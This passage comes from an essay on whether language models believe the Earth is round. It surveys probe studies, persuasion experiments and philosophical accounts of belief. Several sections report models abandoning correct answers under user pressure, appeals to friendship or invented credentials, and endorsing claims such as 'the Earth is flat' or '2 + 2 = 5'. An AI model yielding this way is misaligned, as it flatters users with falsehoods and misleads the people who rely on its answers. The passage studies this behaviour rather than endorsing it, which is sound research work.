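Failures like these may occur partly because researchers often fit detectors on lies that the model did not produce itself, as Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog. A model might be in a different state when it reads someone else's lie than when it tells its own. Better training examples might help, but it would still be difficult to know what the model believed in the first place.

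For now, probes are most trustworthy on short, familiar statements of fact outside role-play, when researchers have fitted the probe on varied statements and chosen the layer carefully. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" are both statements of this kind. If a well-tested probe separates them, the wording and the word "not" are unlikely to explain the result, but common belief is still a likely explanation. It would be reasonable to conclude that the model represents the two claims differently, which is more than the simplest version of the probabilities-only view allows.

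A reversed signal doesn't show that the model has come to believe the Earth is flat. Gemma's signal reversed several times within one argument, and beliefs don't usually change whenever someone else speaks. A stable signal also doesn't prove that a model relies on the Earth being round when it plans a route.

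## Whether a model keeps to one answer and uses its consequences

A model's behaviour is a more direct test than a probe of whether it treats the round Earth as true. If it does, it should say the Earth is round however someone asks, and should rely on that fact in tasks such as planning a route. Most experiments so far have only checked whether the answer stays the same.

### Changing the wording

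*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* cites a 2024 study by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, who found that models answered fairly consistently on simple topics when questions were reworded, translated or put in a different format, and less consistently on controversial topics. The study was mainly about questions of value, so it is only indirect evidence of how consistently models answer questions about the Earth's shape.

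Wording matters more when the prompt contains a false claim. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*) expressed a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked whether Paris was the capital and, separately, whether London was. They counted a model as following the user only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London. They analysed 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion weights, using only the facts that each model got right without the false statement.

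Models followed the false statement most readily when the speaker spoke to them as if to a child, gave an order ("Remember that..."), wrote formally or cited an authority. Suppositions and emotional appeals also worked well. Models were least likely to follow hedged claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of what someone else believed. So a model should be less likely to follow "My brother believes the Earth is flat" than "Remember that the Earth is flat".

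Part of this ranking is sensible, since a brother's opinion is weak evidence. Suppositions are hard to interpret, because a model given "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be following the user's instruction when it answers that London is the capital.

The measure also leaves out cases where a model says yes to both answers, which matter most for Chomsky's sentence. Suppose a model follows the user on 30 facts out of 100, keeps to the original on 50, and says yes to both capitals on the other 20. Du and colleagues would calculate a rate of 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%, and ignore the 20. They asked both questions because they had seen models favour "no" over "yes", a bias that wouldn't produce a double yes. A double yes might still be a simple mistake, but a model that accepted both claims would also give one, so it would be useful to know how often this happened.

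Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less than smaller ones, and post-training usually made models more resistant to them. But the post-trained Qwen3 models followed the user at a high rate at every size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did so more than its base model.

### Arguing with the model

*The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can be persuaded to accept false answers. The researchers chose 1,500 simple questions that GPT-4 could answer and had GPT-4 write arguments for a wrong answer to each. A simulated user stated the wrong answer, then spent up to three more turns repeating it or supporting it with false reasoning, invented credentials or emotional appeals. In the paper's illustration, the user claims that a "Global Institute of Uranology" has announced that the Earth is an infinitely malleable plane.

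After each turn, the researchers repeated the original question with answer options that usually included "don't know". They left this exchange out of the conversation history so that it wouldn't reveal the test in later turns. By the end, GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer on 20.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly, ChatGPT on 50.1%, and Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the five models, on 78.2%. False reasoning worked best in 15 of 20 comparisons, and invented credentials worked best in the other five.

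Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the method on six models, all released in 2024. The table shows how often the models kept their answers through four turns of persuasion.

| Model | General yes-or-no questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 60.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 57.9% | 28.8% |
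| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.3% | 1.5% |

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it keeps to its answers. The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one on medicine, and better than a Llama model ten times its size on both sets. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem, the share of general answers it kept fell from 84.0% to 64.5%. Asking models to state their confidence made them abandon their answers sooner. Further training on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score to 98.6% but left the Llama models below 14%.

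A model that never changed its answer would be no better, since users are sometimes right. Tan, Chin and colleagues therefore tested valid corrections as well as misleading arguments in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025). They found that under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o correctly answered only 27.32% of the difficult exam questions in MMLU-Pro. The model would have got some of the others wrong anyway, so this figure doesn't show how many answers the persuasion changed.

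*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* tested whether newer models would keep rejecting five falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. The researchers appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model cannot really know anything, and used its concessions against it, but gave no evidence for the falsehoods. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment in at least one of five runs.

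In the first round, appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make all eight models, which were available in October 2025, give way, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 the researchers tried eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some resisted the personal appeals, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way later, after conceding that they could not check their own reasoning without relying on it and accepting that they therefore could not reject any particular claim. The most resistant held out until the user began describing the models' own debating tactics to them.

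One argument was that a model trained mostly on the opposite claim would assert that claim just as firmly. This is the training reading of Chomsky's sentence. It may well be true, but it is a bad reason to doubt that the Earth is round. A person can admit that they would have believed the Earth was flat if everyone had taught them so, and still trust the evidence that it is round.

These results show that the newer models can give way, but not how often. Conceding in one of five runs counts the same as conceding in all five, and suspending judgment counts the same as saying that the Earth is flat. The researchers also didn't try the script on people.

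### Whether related answers agree

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still be easily misled. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, when asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always answered Marcelo Viana until several agents answered Jacob Palis.

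The researchers suspected that a fact holds up better if the model also knows the facts around it. They collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions for each, then scored a model's grasp of each fact by

score = (share of right answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares for the related questions)

If a model always answers the main question correctly, and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 80% and 40% of the time, its score is (1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 0.75. If it always gets even one related question wrong, its score is zero.

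They then took only the facts that each model had answered perfectly and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table shows how much accuracy fell when other agents supplied misleading content. This test was milder than the one that reduced accuracy to 33.8%.

| Model | Fall for facts with high scores | Fall for facts with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion weights | 16.0% | 25.7% |
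| Qwen3, 30 billion | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The difference is consistent, but it doesn't prove that related knowledge makes the main answer steadier. A model could do better on both the related questions and the main one simply because the subject is well documented. In a separate experiment, Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 100 new facts. After training on paraphrases alone, it answered 92.4% correctly in ordinary conditions but only 30.9% under pressure. Further training to give the same answer in many different contexts raised accuracy under pressure to 60.6% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged at 93.0%. Training can therefore make an answer steadier, but this method did so directly, not by improving the model's answers to related questions.

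Asking a model to reconsider its answer also helped in nearly every case, but asking it to reason before answering sometimes made things worse. A single agent that gave the right answer made the others noticeably less persuasive, as in Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity.

An unusually large number of facts are related to the Earth's shape, including facts about eclipses, horizons and flight times. If related facts make a fact harder to dislodge, the Earth's shape should be among the hardest, yet models from 2026 dropped the claim that it is round during conversations.

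### Giving way in words

That is less puzzling if a model can say that the Earth is flat while still relying on a round one. Xu and colleagues found a mild version of this in ChatGPT. In about a quarter to nearly half of conversations, depending on the set of questions, it agreed with the user at some point but still chose the right answer when the researchers asked the question separately. For this reason, Huang and colleagues also judged each model by a separate question.

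Asking a separate question is an improvement, but the misleading argument is still in the conversation when the model answers. A model that answers "flat" may still be humouring the user, or playing the part of someone the user has convinced. The persuasion also leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation would start from the original answer.

Models from both rounds endorsed 2 + 2 = 5 or suspended judgment about 2 + 2 = 4, but it would be surprising if they then added up a restaurant bill wrongly. The missing test is easy to run by asking for the bill's total in the same conversation. For the Earth, the equivalent test would be to ask a practical question whose answer depends on its shape.

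GPT-4o did slightly more than repeat the claim. After accepting that the Earth is flat, it wrote that ships fade into haze without dipping below the horizon and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. But these are standard flat-Earth ideas that could have been in its training data, and *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* acknowledges that the model may only have been reasoning from a supposition. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity, by contrast, used its false law to solve problems.

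### From Sydney to Santiago

A useful question has different answers on a globe and on a disc. The usual flat-Earth map puts the North Pole at the centre and draws each place at its true distance from the pole, in the direction of its longitude. Let φ be latitude, with south negative, and Δλ the difference in longitude. One degree along the Earth's surface is about 111.2 kilometres. On a globe, the angle c between two places as seen from the Earth's centre satisfies

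cos c = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

and the distance between them is 111.2 × c, with c in degrees. On the disc, each place lies r = 111.2 × (90 − φ) kilometres from the centre, and the distance d satisfies

d² = r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ cos Δλ

Sydney and Santiago are both about 34 degrees south, and their longitudes differ by 138 degrees. On the globe, the angle between them at the Earth's centre is 102 degrees, which puts them about 11,300 kilometres apart. On the disc, they are about 13,800 and 13,700 kilometres from the centre, and about 25,700 kilometres from each other. At 900 kilometres an hour, the journey would take under 13 hours on the globe and more than 28 on the disc.

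The gap is large because the disc stretches distances in the south. The circle of latitude at 34 degrees south is about 33,200 kilometres long on a globe and 86,600 on the disc. Near the North Pole, distances on the two are almost the same, so northern routes are a poor test of which shape a model is using.

A model that only repeats that the Earth is round may get the Sydney distance wrong. But a model could get the distance right without using the Earth's shape, because airlines fly the route and many web pages give its length. Obscure towns make a better test if they are far south and far apart in longitude.

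| Route | Globe (km) | Disc (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, Australia, to Santiago, Chile | 11,300 | 25,700 |
| Esperance, Australia, to Lüderitz, Namibia | 9,800 | 21,500 |
| Esperance to Tomsk, Russia | 10,600 | 11,000 |
| Tromsø, Norway, to Yakutsk, Russia | 4,400 | 4,400 |

A particularly good question is whether Lüderitz or Tomsk is closer to Esperance, because Lüderitz is closer on the globe but Tomsk is much closer on the disc. A model can answer it without calculating an exact distance. The route from Tromsø to Yakutsk is a check on arithmetic, since a model that gets its length badly wrong may just be bad at calculating distances.

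Some websites calculate the distance between any two towns, so even Esperance and Lüderitz may appear together in a corpus. To rule out memory almost completely, a researcher could choose two random points in the southern oceans and ask how long a ship would take to sail between them. The request shouldn't mention the Earth's shape, and the model shouldn't have a map or search tool. The model could still use the formula for a sphere, which would be fair because choosing that formula relies on the Earth being round.

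A question about directions can test which shape a model is using without requiring a numerical answer. The shortest route from Sydney to Santiago on a globe bends south to about 62 degrees, not far from Antarctica. On the disc, the straight line crosses the North Pacific and the western United States, so a model using the disc should tell a pilot flying this route to check the weather in places such as Utah.

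Time zones do little to distinguish a round Earth from a flat one, because many flat-Earthers believe in a small sun that circles above the disc, which would also bring noon to different places at different times. The southern stars are harder to explain on a flat Earth. People in Sydney and Santiago who face due south see the stars turn around the same point in the sky, but on the disc south means away from the centre, so they would be facing in directions 138 degrees apart.

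### Maps inside the model

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for geography in the activations of the Llama 2 models mentioned earlier. They fitted simple probes that estimated a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produced. Researchers can also ask a model whether there is land or water at each point on a grid of coordinates, then draw a map from its answers.

Either method can produce a recognisable map of the world, but neither shows that the model represents a sphere. Latitude and longitude identify a place equally well on a flat disc, where they give its distance and direction from the centre. Esperance is at 34 degrees south and 122 degrees east on both shapes. The shapes differ in the distances between places, which coordinates alone do not determine.

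For a better test, researchers could fit one probe to positions on a globe and another to positions on the disc, then compare their errors on southern places left out of the fitting. If the globe probe had clearly smaller errors, the activations would contain something closer to the Earth's real geometry. The model might still not use that geometry, so researchers would also need to shift the activations for Lüderitz and check whether the model's distance estimates changed to match.

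### Reasoning as if the Earth were flat

A person who knows that the Earth is round can work out what would follow if it were flat, and then go back to the real answer. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate the two abilities this takes by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

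In one study, GPT-4o and GPT-5, set to reason before answering, answered yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a premise. When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, they were right at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they knew, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and training GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only slightly.

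Some of the questions have debatable answers, which may make the models look worse than they are. One asked models to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model that says no might be ignoring the premise, or it might accept the premise but doubt that a bigger desert makes cacti grow. A question about distances on a disc would be a clearer test because it has only one right answer. Newer models might do better on it.

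Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on invented facts. When they added suppositions only after this training, the networks soon learned to repeat whatever the supposition mentioned. They never did well on questions that the supposition didn't affect, such as where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada. But when the researchers included suppositions in the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of question, and it rose faster if a special symbol marked the suppositions. In ordinary text, words like "if" and "suppose" mark many suppositions, so pretraining on a large corpus could teach the same skill. The researchers suspect that post-training for factual accuracy then makes commercial models less likely to accept suppositions that contradict the facts they have learned.

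Models abandon true answers under persuasion but keep to them when a user asks them to suppose something false. This may be because supposing is the harder task. A persuaded model only has to repeat a claim that is already in the conversation, while a model asked to suppose something has to work out an answer that the conversation doesn't contain. This suggests that much of the yielding in persuasion studies is shallow, although those studies used different models and questions.

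A researcher could use the towns in the table to test both abilities together. The researcher would first ask a model to suppose that the Earth is a disc centred on the North Pole and say whether Lüderitz or Tomsk is closer to Esperance. The researcher would then ask which country Lüderitz is in, and finally which of the two towns is closer to Esperance in reality. A model that answered Tomsk, Namibia and Lüderitz would have reasoned with both shapes of the Earth in one conversation without confusing them.

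## What counts as holding a claim true, and whether people meet the standard

A model that answered Tomsk, Namibia and Lüderitz would have distinguished a flat Earth from a round one, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it believed the Earth is round. Part of the dispute over Chomsky's sentence is about the word "learn". "Know" is factive, meaning nobody can know something false, and "learn that" usually works the same way. Strictly speaking, then, neither a person nor a machine can learn that the Earth is flat. Chomsky's sentence must mean something weaker, such as coming to believe it, and philosophers have several accounts of what believing something requires.

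### Conditions on what is inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four conditions that something inside a model should meet before we call it a belief. They look inside because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on a model. An economist can reward honest forecasts, for example by asking someone for the probability x that a claim is true, then paying them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone who is 90% sure of the claim would earn 91 cents on average by announcing 0.9, but only 90 cents by announcing 1. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

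A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What this would mean for the shape of the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers read from the representation is mostly true, on settled questions the model should be able to answer | "The Earth is round" and other settled facts come out true |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | "The Earth is flat" comes out false, and "the Earth is round and Paris is in France" comes out true |
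| Uniformity | One way of reading the representation works on every subject | A direction calculated from cities or numbers also works on astronomy |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in deciding what to write | Shifting the signal towards "false" changes the routes that the model plans |

The accuracy requirement is related to what philosophers call the principle of charity. People have plenty of false beliefs, but to work out what a speaker of an unknown language believes, we have to start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. In David Lewis's slightly different version, we should also attribute to people the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training.

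Lewis's version implies that a model trained entirely on flat-Earth books believes the Earth is flat, because a person with the same education probably would. The accuracy condition allows the same conclusion if the model is right about other things, such as sums and the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to Lewis's standard mainly because it is easier to test whether an answer is true than whether it was reasonable. They concede that reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially prepared text, as this one would be.

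They illustrate use with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shifted its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model had been relying on the representation. The equivalent test here would be to shift the activations for "the Earth is round" and see whether the model's estimate of the distance from Sydney to Santiago rises towards the figure for a flat disc. Marks and Tegmark's interventions came fairly close to testing use, but they changed how a model labelled statements, not how it planned.

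Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E should replace the old probability of a claim with its probability given E. A user's appeal to friendship is equally likely whether the Earth is round or flat, so it should not change the probability that the Earth is round. The models that changed their answers in response to such appeals failed this standard, at least in what they wrote.

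### Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. The system doesn't need any particular internal representation. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, while predicting the move from its circuits would be impractical.

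By this standard, an assistant believes in a round Earth if assuming that it does lets us predict what it writes about flights, eclipses and the southern stars. Enough correct answers to questions like the one about Lüderitz and Tomsk would show that it does. Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single degree of belief predicted a capable model's answers is evidence of this kind of predictability. The persuasion results make prediction harder but don't rule it out. We might predict the assistant's concessions quite well if we assumed that it believes in a round Earth and strongly wishes to please the user.

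This standard is generous. We can predict how a base model will continue a flat-Earth pamphlet by attributing flat-Earth beliefs to the pamphlet's author, so the author the model is imitating would seem to hold those beliefs too, for as long as the text lasts. The philosopher Ned Block raised a more general problem by imagining a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. Its behaviour would be as predictable as a person's, but it would only be looking up replies, and most people are reluctant to say that it believes anything. No real machine could store so many replies, so the example is a better objection to Dennett's definition than to attributing beliefs to an actual model.

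### Contact with the world, and explanation

A stricter standard would require a connection with the planet itself, which Bender and Koller's octopus lacks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets this question aside but notes two replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, so a model that picked up the word "Earth" from people talking about the planet might also refer to the planet. Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, so a model would have a concept of the Earth if it connected "Earth" in the right ways with "horizon", "orbit" and "map".

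If holding a claim true required direct contact with its subject, many human beliefs would not qualify either. Few people have measured the Earth's curvature or seen it from orbit, and most of us accept its shape on the word of teachers and books. But people have handled balls and plates, so they know what it would mean for a planet to have either shape. A model trained only on text has no such experience, which limits how well it understands the word "round" more than it limits its ability to choose between the claims that the Earth is round and that it is flat.

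The standard in the 2023 essay is explanation. The Earth is round because gravity pulls a large body towards its centre from every side, so the body settles into something close to a sphere. A disc as wide as the Earth would collapse. An assistant can easily write this explanation, but it may be repeating a textbook. A fairer test would be to ask about a case that textbooks are unlikely to cover, such as what would happen to a pile of gravel with the mass of Mars.

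Many adults who firmly believe that the Earth is round would struggle to explain the gravel. If belief required explanation, these adults wouldn't believe that the Earth is round, which seems wrong. Explanation is more plausible as a standard for understanding, and if it is that standard, the essay's complaint has little bearing on whether a model can hold one of the two claims true.

### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

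Understanding belief also involves recognising what others believe, including when they are wrong. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions built from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects. Half of the sentences are true and half were altered to make them false. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks "Do I believe that?" about the same sentence. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just said so.

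Results published in November 2025 covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) gives figures for individual models. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1, an open model trained to reason before answering, acknowledged over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones.

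Ignorance of the facts can't explain this, because the newer models answered correctly about 91% of the time when asked whether the sentences were true. They could also attribute false beliefs to other people, doing so correctly 95% of the time for a "James" or a "Mary", compared with 62.6% for the user. The models had trouble specifically when the user had just said something untrue, and they tended to respond by correcting the user.

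Nguyen and Salim (2026) investigated the reason in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, testing 10 open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap between true and false claims was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". The reversal makes sense if the models were correcting mistakes, since someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken.

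The reasoning that the models wrote before answering supports the same conclusion. About 43% of the samples examined were mainly attempts to check the claim. When the claim was false, the models answered correctly in only 25.1% of those samples, compared with 75.8% of the rest. The researchers then told the models not to check facts, which raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling them they had to check lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, in which the model answers a question about the claim when the user asked about herself. They did not test the leading commercial models, and they studied only single exchanges.

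This result counts against the idea that models are indifferent to truth. A program that only copied patterns from the prompt could easily have answered yes. These models got a trivial question wrong because they compared the claim with stored information about the world. Post-training probably taught them to correct people, but that only works if they can distinguish the claims that need correction.

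The models did worse on the meaning of "know". Dolan reports that when a KaBLE question said someone knew a falsehood, they rarely pointed out that this was impossible. They also handle stories about mistaken people unreliably. In a typical story, a character puts something away and someone moves it while she is out. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models respond to what a character could have seen, but less well than people do, and that small changes to a story can make them answer wrongly.

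### Children who say that the Earth is round

The essay's comparison with people assumes that human minds limit which explanations we can rationally conjecture. Children's ideas about the Earth are a good test of how people deal with two contradictory claims, because the ground looks flat to children but adults tell them the Earth is round.

*Mental models of the earth* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1992) drew on interviews with 60 children aged 6 to 11, which Jeremy Dean describes in *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*. Each child answered 48 questions, beginning with "What shape is the Earth?" Most children first represented the Earth as a circle, but when asked what would happen if you kept walking for a very long time, many of them said you would fall off. The researchers looked for a single picture of the Earth that would make sense of all of each child's answers.

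| Picture of the Earth | Children |
|---|---|
| A sphere with people living all over it | 23 |
| A hollow ball, with people on flat ground inside | 12 |
| Two Earths, a flat one underfoot and a round one in the sky | 8 |
| A flattened ball, with people on the flat parts | 4 |
| A flat disc | 1 |
| A flat rectangle | 1 |
| No consistent picture | 11 |

Only two children thought the Earth was simply flat. Another 24 combined the flat ground they could see with the round planet they had heard about. Vosniadou and Brewer call these combinations synthetic models. In their view, children create them to resolve the contradiction, and accept a true sphere only after giving up assumptions such as the idea that unsupported things fall "down".

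If this is right, many children who say "round" don't yet believe what adults mean by it, and most of them don't believe both claims either. A child who thinks we live inside a hollow ball, for example, has a single, consistent but false picture of the Earth.

Models trained on contradictions seem to behave differently from the children. Pham and colleagues' models kept two conflicting biographies and gave one or the other, with no sign of a compromise like the hollow sphere. But it is hard to see how two employers could be combined, whereas a model trained on both shapes of the Earth could in principle produce a compromise. Researchers could test for this by putting the questions the children were asked to copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

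Later studies have cast doubt on how many children really think this way. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts*, gave the test to adults, who also produced "naive" drawings and answers. Adults presumably know what shape the Earth is, which suggests the instructions and questions were confusing. *Is the world round or flat* gave 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults multiple-choice questions and a selection of three-dimensional models, and even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. In another study, children with a globe in front of them never claimed people could fall off the Earth.

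The critics' methods also have a weakness. Recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, and a globe more or less gives the answer away. A child who picks out the sphere may still have no idea why people on the other side don't fall off. Similarly, a model may do well on a multiple-choice question about a claim and badly on a task that depends on it.

The anthropologist Tim Ingold offers a kinder reading of the children with two Earths. He discusses a girl called Darcy, who says that the Earth is round, then agrees that it isn't when the interviewer uses "earth" to mean the ground. Her answers are consistent on her own terms, because "earth" means the planet in one and the ground in the other. Before concluding that a model holds contradictory beliefs, researchers should likewise check that it is using the words in the same sense both times.

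The dispute over method reflects a disagreement about where children's ideas come from. Gavin Nobes's overview, *Understanding the earth*, contrasts the view that children build theories from intuition with the view that they acquire their ideas from school, parents and the media. If the second view is right, the way children learn that the Earth is round is closer to a language model's than the essay suggests, since both depend heavily on what other people say.

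### Old intuitions in adults

Adults have usually overcome these difficulties, but possibly not completely. In *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), Shtulman and Valcarcel asked what happens to a childhood theory once someone has learned the scientific one. In their fuller 2012 study, 150 college students judged 200 statements about astronomy, evolution, genetics and other subjects as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the rest, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun".

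Scientific American explains that if scientific ideas had fully replaced the earlier ones, students should have handled both kinds of statement equally well. Instead, they were slower and less accurate when science and intuition conflicted. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" our first intuitions. A later study by Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 adults, whose average age was about 20, with 48 adults averaging about 65. It found that the intuitions persisted more than four decades after people had learned the science.

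The statements in each pair are closely matched, but they can't be identical. Shtulman and Young's *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* gives the example of "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight". People have reason to think about the weight of bricks more often than the weight of bubbles, so some of the delay may come from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity can't explain all of it, because adults are also slower to say which of two balls is more likely to float when the wooden one is large and the lead one small, and that task involves no unusual sentences.

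A delay is weak evidence of belief. A student who takes slightly longer to agree that the Earth orbits the sun doesn't believe the reverse, and she would plan a space mission using the correct view. The experiments do suggest that people can keep a rejected idea in a form that still affects their judgments. Pham and colleagues' models did something similar with rival biographies.

### Beliefs in fragments

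People do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs in a stronger sense, where each belief guides what they do. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, since the first two would put the street and the railway roughly at right angles.

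Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed the contradiction as a whole. Once he noticed the problem, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

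Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984) by treating belief as a disposition to act. Someone may be disposed to act as if a claim is true in some situations and as if it is false in others. She then believes both the claim and its negation, but she doesn't believe their conjunction, because she never acts on both at once. Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful when some of our ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, because it keeps the beliefs they produce from affecting the rest.

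On this account, the belief reading of Chomsky's sentence could be true of an ordinary person. Someone might use a globe to work out time zones but picture the world as a flat map when guessing the shortest route to Tokyo. She has acquired the belief that the Earth is round and, for some purposes, the belief that it is flat, without accepting that it is both.

Fragmentation seems a good description of the model that both used and rejected an inverse-cube law of gravity. Egan's argument suggests why a model might benefit from keeping flat-Earth pages separate from its stored facts about navigation. But when a model writes a flat-Earth story or continues a pamphlet, the text doesn't count as a fragment of belief, because a fragment has to guide the believer's own decisions.

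People and language models differ most in how they can correct inconsistencies. Lewis could test his two fragments of belief by walking down Nassau Street with a compass. People also run into evidence without looking for it, as when a phone call wakes a friend on the other side of the world. During pretraining, a base model gets only more text. An assistant with a search tool can look things up, which helps, but the simulated search results in *Believe It or Not* could mislead a model as well as correct it. People who trust any official-looking page have the same problem, but they also have evidence from outside text.

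People also have to answer for what they have said. If a colleague tells you on Monday that the Earth is round and on Tuesday that it is flat, you can demand an explanation, and she will have to withdraw one of the claims or lose your trust. That pressure makes people compare beliefs they might otherwise never have considered together. A user can hold a model to its words within a conversation, but a new conversation usually starts with no record of the last, unless the developer has added a memory. Even if the model admits in one conversation that it contradicted itself, it may give either answer in the next.
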